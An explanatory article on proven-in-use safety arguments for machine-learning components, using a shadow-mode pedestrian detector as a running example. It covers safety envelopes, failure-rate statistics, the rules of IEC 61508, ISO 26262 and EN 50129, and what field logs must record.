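# Proven-in-use arguments for machine-learning components, built from shadow-mode and safety-envelope field data

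## What the argument claims and where the data come from

A proven-in-use argument is a safety argument based on a component's documented record in operation. The component has already worked for a long time, and engineers use the number of failures recorded in that time to infer how often it will fail in future. Engineers usually justify a safety-critical component differently, by showing that they specified what it must do, designed it to that specification and tested it against the specification. Suppliers have long made proven-in-use arguments for sensors, operating systems and other products that existed before the systems they were to be used in. Some researchers now want to do the same for machine-learning (ML) components, whose behaviour comes from training data rather than written rules.

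Suppose a carmaker has trained a pedestrian detector, a neural network that receives images from a camera behind the windscreen and reports where there are people. The carmaker installs it in customers' cars but connects it to nothing that moves the car. The driver does the braking, with help from an older radar-based emergency brake, and the detector's reports go only into a log. After a year or two the carmaker would like to let the detector trigger the brakes, and offers the log as evidence that this would be safe. The argument has four steps:

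1. The car records what the detector reported, with enough camera and sensor data to reconstruct the scene.
2. A reviewer or an automatic procedure decides, for each recorded output, whether it was right. Engineers call this adjudication.
3. From the numbers of right and wrong outputs, a statistician calculates an upper bound on the detector's failure probability, meaning the chance that it fails on an occasion drawn at random from its operation.
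4. The carmaker uses the bound to support a claim about future use: in the conditions for which the detector is meant, it will fail no more often than this.

The conditions in the last step are called the operational design domain (ODD) and include road types, weather and light. The claim goes into a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

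Any of the steps can fail while the others hold. A complete log doesn't help much if the reviewers overlook the same half-hidden pedestrians that the detector overlooked, and a faultless count from dry Californian summers is poor evidence about a Norwegian winter. Even a good count is not normally enough to support a safety case by itself. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) hold that statistics alone rarely give enough confidence in critical software, and that an assessor usually also needs to know how the software works inside. Little is known about how a large neural network works inside, so the safety case depends more on the field record.

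### Why engineers want a field record

Engineers can check ordinary software against its specification instead of counting its failures. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains why this does not work well for a component like the pedestrian detector. Nobody knows how to define, in terms of pixels, an image that contains a car. In practice the training examples are the specification, which is always incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. Engineers have to assume that the network behaves sensibly between the examples. Mathematical proof helps only a little, because existing methods establish robustness against narrow classes of image changes and do not scale to large networks, so engineers have to rely on testing.

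A test measures the error rate on labelled images that the developers have set aside. This rate applies on the road only if the images resemble road conditions, and often they do not. A mismatch between the data a network learned from and the data it receives after deployment is called distribution shift. The National Academies describe a medical imaging system that is trained on patients at a university hospital and then moved to a hospital with very different patients, such as military veterans or people from rural areas. They also describe a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background. A pedestrian detector could similarly rely on kerbs and zebra crossings, and a test set from the same streets as the training set would not reveal this. Developers cannot check some of the assumptions behind a good test result before deployment, especially those about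 kinds of objects missing from the network's training data.

Field data partly address this difficulty, because the inputs come from the roads, seasons and cameras the detector will have to work with. But the log still lacks anything that did not happen on those roads in those months.

There is also a practical obstacle, which Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service* describes as a chicken-and-egg problem. People want to know that an automated car is safe before they allow large numbers of them onto public streets, but only large numbers of cars on public streets produce the data. The robotaxi company Waymo reports more than 270 million driverless miles through July 2026, enough for a serious statistical comparison with human drivers, but a newcomer has no comparable record. A silent detector partly solves this problem because it can build up a record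 while someone else is responsible for the car.

Arguing about one component at a time should also take less data. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) argues that if engineers can work out which conditions on the components are sufficient for the safety of the vehicle, they can establish those conditions with smaller and cheaper data sets than road tests of the whole vehicle would need. One reason is that a detector in city traffic encounters pedestrians every day, whereas human drivers go tens of thousands of miles between serious crashes. However, the saving depends on the quality of the analysis that links the component to the vehicle, and that analysis can't be derived from the log.

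### Two ways to collect outputs safely

The carmaker's arrangement is an example of shadow mode, which runs a component on live inputs and records its outputs without letting them affect the system. Tesla made the term familiar. *Tesla to build self-driving tech into all cars* (Chapman, 2016) reported that the company would fit self-driving hardware to every new car and run the system in shadow mode, to learn when it might have avoided or caused an accident if it had been in control. Elon Musk hoped to show regulators a statistically significant amount of data, after which "we can allow it to take action". His plan follows the outline of the four-step argument, but it covers an entire driving system and leaves the difficult steps unresolved. In a letter that Automotive Testing Technology International quotes, Tesla describes features that "run in the background without actuating vehicle controls"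 in hundreds of thousands of customers' cars, and says the data let it compare those features with how people drive.

Academic work describes a closely related method called "silent testing". *Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation* (Wang, 2021) presents a version in which a virtual automated vehicle receives the real sensor inputs but is not connected to the real actuators. A human or an older automated system drives the actual car, and the virtual vehicle makes its own decisions independently at the same time.

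A safety envelope lets the component act, but only within limits that a separate mechanism enforces by blocking or replacing unsafe output. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes one common form, the Doer/Checker/Fallback structure. The "doer", typically built with ML, proposes a manoeuvre. A checker examines the proposal, and a selector then approves it, rejects it or switches to a fallback that brings the car to a state of minimal risk. In the pedestrian detector's case, this might mean that the detector can request gentle braking by itself but hard braking only when the radar also finds an obstacle. The old emergency brake would stay in place for the people the detector misses. The European space-standards body ECSS (2024) recommends a similar architecture, called a "safety cage", in its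 machine-learning handbook.

Both arrangements let engineers observe the component's outputs at little risk. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) calls such outputs "safe probes" and counts each one as a success or a failure, with separate tallies for each driving situation.

### The older argument

The idea of trusting a product because of its record is much older than its use for machine learning. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronic systems, grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. Each level sets a maximum rate of dangerous failures. For functions that operate continuously, the limit falls from one failure in 100,000 hours at SIL 1 to one in 100 million at SIL 4. The car industry's counterpart, ISO 26262, uses automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL), from A to D. Engineers assign an ASIL based on how severe the harm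 could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could occur, and how well a driver could prevent it. The ASIL determines how rigorous the development must be.

An annex to IEC 61508 gives guidance on inferring the reliability of pre-developed software from operational experience. BSI's *Road vehicles functional safety supporting processes* lists the "proven in use argument" among the supporting processes in ISO 26262. The IEC guidance was written for software that had already been in use but might lack the required documentation. Ladkin and Littlewood mention process-control software that is widely used in Europe but was not developed by the standard's methods. Both are critical of the annex. Ladkin (2015), announcing their guide on a mailing list for safety engineers, called the annex insufficient and in some respects misleading. It had then been in the standard for 18 years.

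*Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"* (Ladkin, 2013) gives a hypothetical example of how a proven-in-use argument can fail. A supplier sells a robust temperature sensor. A hundred units with the current software have logged over half a million hours within a year without a dangerous failure. The supplier now offers the sensor, with newer peripheral chips, for a plant where extreme heat occurs daily rather than only in rare emergencies. In these conditions the new chips raise error signals more often, sometimes four at once, which the software has never had to handle. About every two weeks, a memory buffer overflows and the sensor stops, whereas SIL 1 would allow this about once in ten years. The supplier's log was accurate, but the hours came from plants that shut down soon after the temperature spiked, so the software restarted before the fault could build up.

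The idea of extending the argument to learned components dates back to at least 2020. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) lists proven in use as one way such components could enter safety-critical products, because many standards already accept it. The paper also says that the software must stay identical, down to the binary, throughout the period the record covers. This condition is awkward for neural networks, which developers like to retrain every few months.

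### Records with and without authority

Ladkin's sensor had authority because the plants relied on its readings, and somebody would probably have noticed the consequences if it had gone silent. The pedestrian detector has no authority, so its log supports different conclusions.

When the detector misses a pedestrian in shadow mode, the driver brakes as usual, and no crash, complaint or repair bill results from the miss. A year without accidents is therefore compatible with a detector that missed nobody and with one that missed hundreds. Someone can tell the two apart only by searching the recordings for people the detector did not report. Relying on a component does not guarantee that its failures will be discovered either (in Ladkin's story, the error log caused the breakdown), but those failures at least affect its users.

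The silent record is easier to judge in one respect. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. As long as no intervention has altered the course of events, the analyst can see from the later recording whether the manoeuvre would have been safe. Once the monitor has intervened, the analyst has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, since a car that braked and came to no harm may not have needed to brake. This problem affects the pedestrian detector less than it would affect a planner, because the car's next move doesn't change whether a person is in front of the camera. It still arises when the analyst has to decide whether the person was *in the car's path*, which depends on where the car would have gone.

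A component that acts also affects the inputs it receives later. Wang encountered this problem in shadow mode. Once the virtual vehicle would have driven differently from the real one, the objects detected by the real sensors are in the wrong places for it, so Wang has to transform their coordinates and limit how long each virtual vehicle runs before a new one starts. A detector that only reports what is in an image does not need a virtual vehicle, but its images still come from cars driven by people, at speeds and distances those people choose. If the detector later controls the brakes, drivers may pay less attention and approach crossings faster. The newsletter *Understanding Robots* similarly notes that robotaxi results with a safety driver on board do not necessarily predict results without one. The shadow record is therefore good evidence of what the detector reports under current driving,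 but only indirect evidence about a car that acts on those reports. Operation inside a safety envelope is an intermediate case, because the component's approved outputs do move the car.

### One encounter as the unit

To calculate a failure rate, engineers must first decide what to divide the number of failures by. The standard unit is the demand, an occasion on which the component must give a correct output, and the choice of occasion can change the rate enormously. Salako and Muhammad count every invocation of their monitor as a demand, but not every camera or radar sample that feeds it. Herd and colleagues ran an object detector on a public set of street images and counted each labelled person in each image as a demand. The detector found 16,101 of 24,650, or about 65 percent. This count gives a distant, half-hidden figure the same weight as someone directly ahead, and a moving car takes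 many more pictures of the same person as it approaches. The result therefore does not mean that a car with this detector would miss a third of pedestrians.

Braking depends on a timely report, so for the carmaker's detector one demand is one encounter with a pedestrian in the car's path, however many images the camera takes. If the detector does not report the pedestrian early enough for the car to brake, the failure is a false negative. A false positive, a report of a pedestrian who does not exist, can also be dangerous, for instance when a lorry is following closely. It occurs outside any such encounter, so it needs a separate count and limit.

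This example assumes that the carmaker's target is at most 1 failure in 10,000 encounters. The figure is invented, and a real one would have to come from a hazard analysis of a particular car. It happens to equal the strictest of four per-demand limits that Ladkin and Littlewood tabulate from IEC 61508. According to their table, if the statistical assumptions hold, supporting that limit with 95 percent confidence requires about 30,000 demands without a failure, and 99 percent confidence requires about 46,000. A fleet of 3,000 cars, each with ten such encounters a year, would reach 30,000 in one year.

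## What safety standards require of a proven-in-use claim

Thirty thousand encounters without a miss would meet the carmaker's own target of 1 failure in 10,000, but a certifier will compare the record with the rules of a standard. IEC 61508, ISO 26262 and EN 50129, the European standard for electronic railway signalling, all contain rules for proven-in-use claims, and their committees wrote them with conventional hardware and software in mind. All three call for a long record from a product that has hardly changed. They differ greatly in how long the record must be and how much statistical analysis it needs.

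### The route through IEC 61508

A supplier who develops software by the methods of IEC 61508 from the start follows route 1S. Route 2S, the proven-in-use route, is for products that were developed another way but have a long operating history. Clause 7.4.10 of the standard's second part requires route 2S suppliers, among other things, to analyze the impact of every difference between the old operating environment and the new one, as the chipmaker Analog Devices explains in *The Math Behind Proven in Use*. The clause doesn't indicate which differences matter, but Analog Devices suggests temperature range, clock speed, power supply and the spread of input values.

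Omron's *Can an E/E/PE safety-related system contain hardware and/or software* (E/E/PE stands for electrical, electronic and programmable electronic) summarises further conditions from part 2. If the conditions of use differ, the supplier must show by analysis and testing that undiscovered systematic faults are unlikely enough for the SIL in question. A systematic fault is part of the design, so the same input triggers it every time. The assessor must also weigh the design's complexity and novelty, which count against a neural network. The 61508 Association's *Technical Guide Proven in Use* (2023) calls the requirements "very demanding". Users need at least a formal system for collecting reliability data that separates safe failures from dangerous ones, a record of the hours in use, evidence that the new application is clearly comparable, and evidence of how the manufacturer manages quality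 and configuration.

The figures for operating time are in Annex D of part 7, which is guidance rather than a requirement. The annex (IEC, 2000) allows a supplier to add up demands or hours from several sites on four conditions. The software version must be identical to the one the supplier now wants to use, the operational profile (how often each kind of input occurs in use) must be similar, there must be an effective system for reporting and documenting failures, and the record must satisfy the statistical assumptions behind the annex's formulas.

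The Ariane 5 rocket shows why the profile matters. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) recounts how its engineers reused a guidance subsystem from Ariane 4 and cut back on testing because the subsystem had a good record. Ariane 5's horizontal acceleration was greater than Ariane 4's had ever been, so a variable overflowed, the main and back-up computers both crashed, and the first flight failed.

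Part 7 also describes a looser measure called field experience. It requires an unchanged specification, ten systems in different applications, and 100,000 operating hours with at least a year of records, according to *Beitrag zur Entwicklung einer alternativen Vorgehensweise für eine Proven-in-Use-Argumentation in der Automobilindustrie* (Schlummer, 2012), a German dissertation on the car industry's version of the argument. These figures come with no confidence level. By the calculation that follows, 100,000 hours would not support even SIL 1.

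### Where the hours come from

Suppose a component fails with probability *p* on each demand, and each demand is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through *n* demands without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which for small *p* is very close to e^(−*np*). The larger *p* is, the less likely a long clean record becomes. The statistician looks for the value of *p* at which a record this clean would occur with a probability of only 1 − *C*, where *C* is the confidence level, and treats anything higher as ruled out. Setting e^(−*np*) equal to 1 − *C* gives:

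*n* = −ln(1 − *C*) / *p*

Claiming a failure probability of at most *p* per demand requires about 3.0/*p* demands without a failure at 95% confidence, 4.6/*p* at 99%, and 1.2/*p* at 70%. For a function that operates continuously, hours of operation *T* replace the number of demands and a failure rate per hour λ replaces *p*, with the same numerators. A component exactly at the limit would get through the required demands or hours without a failure one time in twenty at the 95% level, and three times in ten at the 70% level.

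If failures have occurred, the statistician works out instead how likely *f* or fewer failures would be. The answer involves the chi-squared distribution, which statisticians have long tabulated:

*T* = χ²(*C*; 2*f* + 2) / 2λ

Here χ²(*C*; 2*f* + 2) is the value that a chi-squared variable with 2*f* + 2 degrees of freedom stays below with probability *C*. For no failures at 95% confidence it is 5.991, and half of that is the familiar multiplier of 3.0. For one failure the multiplier is 4.7, because the chance of seeing at most one failure when *m* are expected is e^(−*m*)(1 + *m*), which equals 0.05 when *m* is 4.74. A single missed pedestrian would therefore raise the carmaker's requirement from about 30,000 encounters to about 47,000.

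One failure raises the multiplier proportionally more at low confidence. At 70% confidence, it doubles the multiplier from 1.2 to 2.4. The proportional increase shrinks as failures accumulate, and Schlummer's table gives a multiplier of 106 for a hundred failures, only slightly more than the number of failures. In principle, a component can therefore fail repeatedly and still pass if it has run for long enough. Annex D has no such provision, because its formulas assume that no failure has occurred. Analog Devices also reports a school of thought that accepts no systematic failures and requires engineers to fix the cause and start counting again.

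This holds only if the failures are independent and equally likely throughout the record. Assessors have told Ladkin and Littlewood that many developers want to calculate a SIL directly from their operating hours. Ladkin and Littlewood say this generally won't work because those conditions do not hold.

### A disagreement by a factor of ten

Each SIL covers a range of failure rates, and published accounts differ over which end of the range belongs in the formula. For continuous operation, SIL 1 runs from one dangerous failure in a million hours to one in 100,000. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, uses the higher rate and gets 300,000 failure-free hours for 95% confidence. Schäbe and Braband give the same figure as the minimum for a SIL 1 claim under IEC 61508. The table in the standard uses the lower rate and requires 3 million hours.

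| SIL | Dangerous failures per hour | Hours at 95% in Annex D | Hours at 95% in Ladkin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 million | 300,000 |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 30 million | 3 million |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 300 million | 30 million |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 3 billion | 300 million |

The Annex D figures come from the 2000 edition. Analog Devices gets the same 30 million hours for SIL 2 from the 2010 table, so the revision did not change the requirement. A supplier who relies on Annex D for SIL 1 therefore needs 3 million hours. Ladkin's arithmetic is sound, but it gives the hours of operation needed to support the upper limit of each band. Analog Devices suggests that the committee may have chosen a stricter limit because a component is usually only part of a safety function, and the committee wanted to allow it a tenth of the permitted failures.

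The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. Schäbe and Braband estimate that the machines had run for about 50,000 hours without a flaw by the day before the first incident. That is a sixth of Ladkin's figure for SIL 1 and a sixtieth of the figure in Annex D, so the record was too short even by the more lenient of the two. One of the software faults appeared only when an operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds.

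Annex D also has a column in demands, but it is for functions with less than one demand a year. Analog Devices derives that column from the hourly figures by assuming one demand in 10,000 hours. The pedestrian detector has ten demands a year, so the hourly column applies. Schlummer gives 400 operating hours a year as the car industry's usual assumption, at which 3,000 cars accumulate 1.2 million hours in a year. That is too few for SIL 1, even if the year is clean, although the 30,000 demands in the same year would be enough for SIL 3 in the demand column.

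The two measures also differ in meaning. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* argues that the standard's "average probability of dangerous failure on demand" is strictly a measure of unavailability, the share of time in which a function cannot respond at all. A detector that overlooks a pedestrian while running normally is still available, so the error counts towards a failure probability per encounter but not towards unavailability.

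### A narrower rule for software

Part 3 of IEC 61508, which deals with software, refers readers to part 2 for the proven-in-use requirements of Route 2S, but part 2 excludes software. The technical specification IEC TS 61508-3-1, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016), sets out requirements for software directly and is meant to replace that reference in a future edition. It covers only SIL 1 and SIL 2 claims. Schlummer puts ASIL D, the strictest grade for cars, at the level of SIL 3, so software for an ASIL D function would be outside the specification's scope.

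The supplier must have a description of the software that meets the standard's rules for a requirements specification and covers the previous use. A reseller's summary of the IEC specification adds that the hardware, compiler settings, configuration and interfaces should closely match those of the earlier use, and that the supplier should analyse any deviation. According to one of the notes, hidden internal states can change how software executes even when the recorded combination of conditions is the same. This matters for the pedestrian detector because it tracks people from one image to the next. According to another note, proven in use may be difficult to demonstrate when the inputs are analogue. This also affects the detector, because a camera measures continuously varying light and two images of the same street are practically never identical.

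IEC lists 2027 as the specification's stability date, so the text should stay unchanged until then. The committee will then turn it into a standard, or confirm, amend, replace or withdraw it. In a February 2016 talk, Ladkin said Annex D had not changed since the 1997 edition and that a new German working group would send proposals to the team that maintains part 3. The options ranged from minimal corrections to a separate, more detailed report.

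### The car industry's version

Clause 14 of ISO 26262, part 8, covers the proven-in-use argument. The product under examination, the "candidate", can be a whole system, a piece of hardware or software, or an algorithm. Its manufacturer adds up the operating hours of all the vehicles that contain it and counts the incidents it caused that could have violated a safety goal. Schlummer, who worked from a 2010 draft, gives the following limits and the failure-free hours needed to support them at 70% confidence. The last column shows how many cars would accumulate those hours in one year, at 400 hours per car.

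| ASIL | Highest incident rate per hour | Failure-free hours | Cars needed for one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10⁻⁷ | 12 million | 30,000 |
| B and C | 10⁻⁸ | 120 million | 300,000 |
| D | 10⁻⁹ | 1.2 billion | 3 million |

Analog Devices applies the formula from the 2018 edition, also at 70%, and again gets 12 million hours for a rate of 10⁻⁷. Schlummer criticises the confidence level because engineers normally use 90% or more, and at 95% ASIL D would require 3 billion hours. Even at 70%, ASIL D requires four times as many hours as SIL 3 in Annex D, because its target rate is ten times lower. For products that have only recently entered service, the draft permits rates three times as high for an interim period, as long as no incident has occurred. Schlummer finds no reason given for this factor.

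In addition to the hours requirement, each unit must have been under observation for at least a year. The manufacturer must also analyse any change to the candidate or its surroundings, including software corrections, new development tools, a different place in the vehicle and updates to neighbouring components. New calibration data count as a change if they can affect the candidate's behaviour in a way that might violate a safety goal. The manufacturer can disregard a change only after showing that it does not affect the safety of the whole system.

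Schlummer also finds the definition of an incident too vague, since almost any fault has some *potential* to violate a safety goal. The clause also fits poorly with the standard's scope, which excludes systems already in production or development when ISO 26262 appeared. These products are the most likely to have a long record, and some experts have concluded that the clause can never be applied. Schlummer disagrees, because the clause describes cases in which manufacturers may use it.

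At 1.2 million hours a year, the carmaker's 3,000 cars would need ten years without a relevant miss to meet the table's requirement for ASIL A, a hundred for ASIL B and a thousand for ASIL D. A large manufacturer with a popular model could reach ASIL B in a year, which is a good reason to put a silent detector in every car instead of only in a small test fleet.

### Rail

For SIL 3 and SIL 4, the 2003 edition of the railway standard EN 50129, as Schäbe and Braband quote it, recommends 1 million hours of operation and at least two years of experience with different equipment. It also recommends a safety analysis and detailed documentation of changes, including minor ones. The recommendation includes no confidence level, and Schäbe and Braband remark that the standard does not explain the recommendation further.

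A million hours without a dangerous failure is far too little to demonstrate statistically the grades it is used to support. At 95% confidence, it supports an upper bound of about 3 dangerous failures per million hours, which is 30 times the upper limit for SIL 3 in IEC 61508 and 300 times that for SIL 4. The figure makes sense only as an addition to the other evidence in a railway safety case. KTA 3507, a German nuclear rule that Schlummer describes, comes closer to a statistical demonstration. It requires at least ten units with two years of operation, 10 million hours in total, and a failure rate with a 95% confidence interval from the chi-squared distribution.

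### Why machine learning fits these rules badly

The rules about unchanged versions leave little room for retraining. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, interpret the standards as requiring both the software binary and the microprocessor to stay completely the same. Retraining usually changes only a network's weights, the numbers it has learned, and leaves the program code alone. Under ISO 26262, new weights still amount to a changed candidate, because weights determine what the detector reports at least as directly as calibration data would.

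ISO 26262 lets a manufacturer argue that a change is harmless. This can work for conventional software, because an engineer can trace which functions a correction affects and show that the others are unchanged. Morikawa and Matsubara point out that nobody can analyse the impact of retraining in such detail, and conclude that engineers must revalidate the whole system each time. Unless the carmaker can justify carrying over some of the old evidence, it must collect all the evidence again for every new version. A detector retrained every three months would then never complete the one-year minimum, whatever the size of the fleet.

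The rule makes sense because a field record is evidence about the version that produced it, and a retrained network may miss pedestrians that its predecessor detected. But the rule forces developers to choose between using a field log as evidence for the current detector and using it to improve the detector. The images of missed pedestrians are the ones they would most like to train the next version on, and doing so produces a new component with no record. To keep the record, they have to leave the detector unchanged, including its known weakness.

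The preference for failure-free records adds to the difficulty. Everyone expects a neural network to be wrong occasionally, and Morikawa and Matsubara believe that current standards do not allow a design with an explicit probability of missing its safety requirements. An assessor who wants every failure fixed and the count restarted would never finish with such a component. The chi-squared formula suits ML better because each failure increases the operating time required but does not restart the count. It may still be unclear which wrong outputs to count as failures. Morikawa and Matsubara note that ISO 21448, a companion to ISO 26262, treats wrong ML outputs as performance limitations, but in one of their own designs they treat such outputs like component failures.

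Morikawa and Matsubara compared proven in use with four other ways of fitting an ML component into these standards. They scored each from 0 to 3 on development work, extra hardware, difficulty and the work needed after retraining, with lower scores being better.

| Design concept | Development | Hardware | Difficulty | After retraining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate safety monitor | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
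| Three or more redundant ML components | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| Assessed development process | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Measured rate of dangerous outputs | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Proven in use | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Morikawa and Matsubara call proven in use the cheapest and easiest of the five, but the entry behind its score of 3 in the fourth column reads "relearning is not allowed". The scores are rough judgements, and adding them up hides the difference between expensive work and a forbidden step. They prefer the assessed process and the measured rate, both of which engineers can repeat for a new version.

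Shadow mode eases the problem a little. Because a detector in shadow mode has no influence on the car, the carmaker can freeze one version to collect its year of records while training a successor on the same recordings. However, the frozen version will be at least a year old when it is first allowed to brake the car.

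## How shadow mode and safety envelopes produce a record

A frozen version of the detector yields a year of evidence only if the cars store the right data while it runs. Engineers have to decide before the year begins what data the cars will store and send back, because the cars soon overwrite everything else.

### The path through a silent component

In shadow mode, the carmaker's detector receives the same camera images as it would if it controlled the brakes. The car records the detector's output along with the radar readings, the car's speed and the driver's use of the pedals. According to *AUTOPSY* (2025), a paper on privacy in connected cars, the data that engineers collect in shadow mode vary a good deal with what they want to find out. A log designed for debugging may therefore be useless for estimating a failure rate.

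The memory is usually a ring buffer, in which the newest data overwrite the oldest. When a trigger fires, the car copies the buffer, including the seconds before the trigger, to permanent storage. Those seconds matter most for the pedestrian detector, because the driver brakes after the detector should have reported somebody. Wang developed such a buffer for silent testing, with triggers based on an index of how critical the virtual vehicle's situation is.

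Some evidence suggests that shadow mode finds faults that ordinary tests miss. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) upgraded the skills of a simulated robot arm over six rounds. Each new version went through isolated tests and then ran in shadow mode before it could take control. Shadow mode revealed 40 percent of the regressions that the isolated tests had missed. Because the experiment was a simulation, this figure is weak evidence of how well shadow mode would find faults on roads.

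### The path through an envelope

In a Doer/Checker/Fallback structure, what happens to an output depends on the limits the checker enforces. ECSS describes these limits in terms of catastrophic states, such as a crash, and the warning states that lead to them. The checker has to step in during a warning state, before it becomes catastrophic, and can either prevent a change or force one. The carmaker's checker prevents a change when it refuses a request for hard braking because the radar finds no obstacle, while the radar brake forces one when it stops the car for a pedestrian the detector has not reported.

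Waymo's robotaxis use this kind of arrangement. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), a generative ML model produces the car's trajectories and a separate onboard validation layer verifies them.

ECSS warns against limits that are too loose and limits that are too tight, which restrict what the component can do. Tight limits also spoil the record, because the component seldom acts on its own. A system may also have several checkers. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) propose a monitor with separate guards for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. The log has to show which guard intervened, because the detector may be working perfectly when the environmental guard takes over in fog.

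ECSS advises that when a safety cage finds an invalid output, engineers should log the inputs and outputs of both the ML algorithm and the cage, plus a rolling window of data from just before. This is sound advice for investigating a fault, but it is not enough for a proven-in-use argument, because a log of violations leaves out the approved outputs that an analyst needs to calculate a rate.

### What a log entry must contain

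Salako and Muhammad ask for the component's version and configuration, the synchronised inputs a reviewer will need later, and tags for the ODD and operating mode. Every entry should also include the output and the time. Because of how the cars collect the data, entries should also record who or what was in control and why the car kept the recording.

| Field | In the pedestrian detector's log | Problem if it is missing |
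|---|---|---|
| Version | Network weights, program code, camera settings | The count mixes several detectors |
| Synchronised inputs | Images, radar readings, speed, steering | Nobody can reconstruct where the pedestrian was |
| Output | Every report, and every "no pedestrian" | A miss looks the same as a detector that was switched off |
| Time | One clock for all sensors and outputs | Nobody can tell whether a report came early enough |
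| ODD tags | Road type, light, weather, speed band | A gap in the record, such as winter nights, stays hidden |
| Control | Driver, detector, checker or radar brake | The analyst credits the detector with somebody else's braking |
| Reason for keeping | Name of the trigger, or "random sample" | The analyst cannot correct for selection |

Such detailed logging has a precedent in the Safety Pilot, a large US government trial of warning systems in connected cars. The vehicles recorded their own data and external sensor data ten times a second, with synchronised video. Analysts later went through the recordings and added the road geometry, manoeuvre, lighting and weather by hand.

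The kind of failure matters as much as the number of failures. Salako and Muhammad studied logs that record a monitor's failures without distinguishing false alarms from missed dangers. An assessor who tries to use such a log cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

### From frames to encounters

The log is a stream of frames or decisions, and somebody has to divide it into demands. *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic emergency braking (AEB) system from the carmaker Li Auto. The system makes 20 decisions a second, each from the last 60 frames. The labelled training set has 10,000 recorded events, which give about a million overlapping windows, so the same material could count as 10,000 cases or as a million.

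Counting every decision makes almost any component look excellent, because nearly all of them are decisions not to brake when there is nothing to brake for. At an average of 40 km/h, 10 million km of driving takes 250,000 hours, and a system that makes 20 decisions per second makes 18 billion in that time. If it missed 10,000 pedestrians, with one wrong decision for each, its failure rate per decision would still be below one in a million.

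An invented sample log from Salako and Muhammad shows why counting every invocation as a demand would be awkward for the carmaker. Six consecutive entries cover half a second of one approach, during which the distance to the object ahead falls from 24.6 to 20.9 metres, at about 7.4 metres per second. The monitor raises one false alarm and misses one danger, both of which are failures. Counting invocations gives two failures in six demands, whereas counting encounters gives a single demand, whose result depends on a rule that the engineers should have written down beforehand. Neighbouring entries also tend to be right or wrong together, which the simple statistics do not allow for.

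For the pedestrian detector, such a rule could start an encounter when a person enters the car's path and end it when the car has stopped or passed. The stopping distance sets the deadline for reporting the person. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 14 metres to stop, plus another 4 metres if the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond. A detector that first reports the person at 15 metres has therefore failed, however many later frames it gets right. It has passed if it reports the person at 30 metres, even if it then loses them for two frames before finding them again. The rule must not rely on the detector to identify encounters, because the count would then omit any it missed.

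### What each record leaves out

A shadow-mode record contains the detector's report and the driver's reaction, but the car never acts on the report. If the detector mistakes a reflection in a shop window for a pedestrian, the record doesn't show whether braking for it would have caused a rear-end collision. Within a safety envelope, the detector can brake gently for the reflection, and the log records how the following driver coped.

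However, the envelope interrupts an event just when it becomes informative. Suppose the detector requests hard braking and the checker blocks the request because the radar finds nothing. The detector may have falsely detected a pedestrian, or the radar may have missed a real one. The log shows a refusal in both cases, so an analyst cannot count every refusal as a detector failure. An approval does not prove that the detector was right either, since the radar may have picked up a lamp post.

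A missed pedestrian leaves even less of a record. The detector requests nothing, so the checker has nothing to reject, and the only sign of the miss is that the radar brake or the driver intervenes. The detector may report the person a moment later, when the car is already slowing down, so a reviewer has to work out whether that report would have come early enough at the original speed.

One remedy is to observe events without the intervention first. Salako and Muhammad cite an experiment in which Terrosi and colleagues recorded simulated runs of a controller, then replayed them with the safety monitor switched on, because the monitor can alter or remove the sequence of events that leads to an accident. The carmaker could do something similar on the road by running the detector and its checker together silently before letting either affect how the car drives. It would then know what the checker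 would have refused and what happened without that intervention.

### What the cars send back

So far the example has assumed that the cars keep every encounter, but no fleet can do this. *From Big Data to Fast Data* (Reis, Henle and colleagues, 2026) explains that a car can record, transmit and process only a limited part of its data stream, most of which repeats common scenes. The car therefore has to select what to keep while it drives. Privacy restricts the choice further, and *AUTOPSY* proposes a "privacy manager" to control which data leave the vehicle.

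Reis and colleagues distinguish several kinds of trigger. A rule-based trigger fires when a signal crosses a threshold, as in a crash recorder. A semantic trigger fires on content, such as a particular kind of object. An error-based trigger fires when behaviour differs from what was expected. They class shadow mode as error-based, since the car saves the scene when the silent system's output differs from what the driver does. Other triggers compare a scene with the data already collected and keep it if it is unusual. *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023) credits Tesla as the first company to propose such selection on mass-produced cars.

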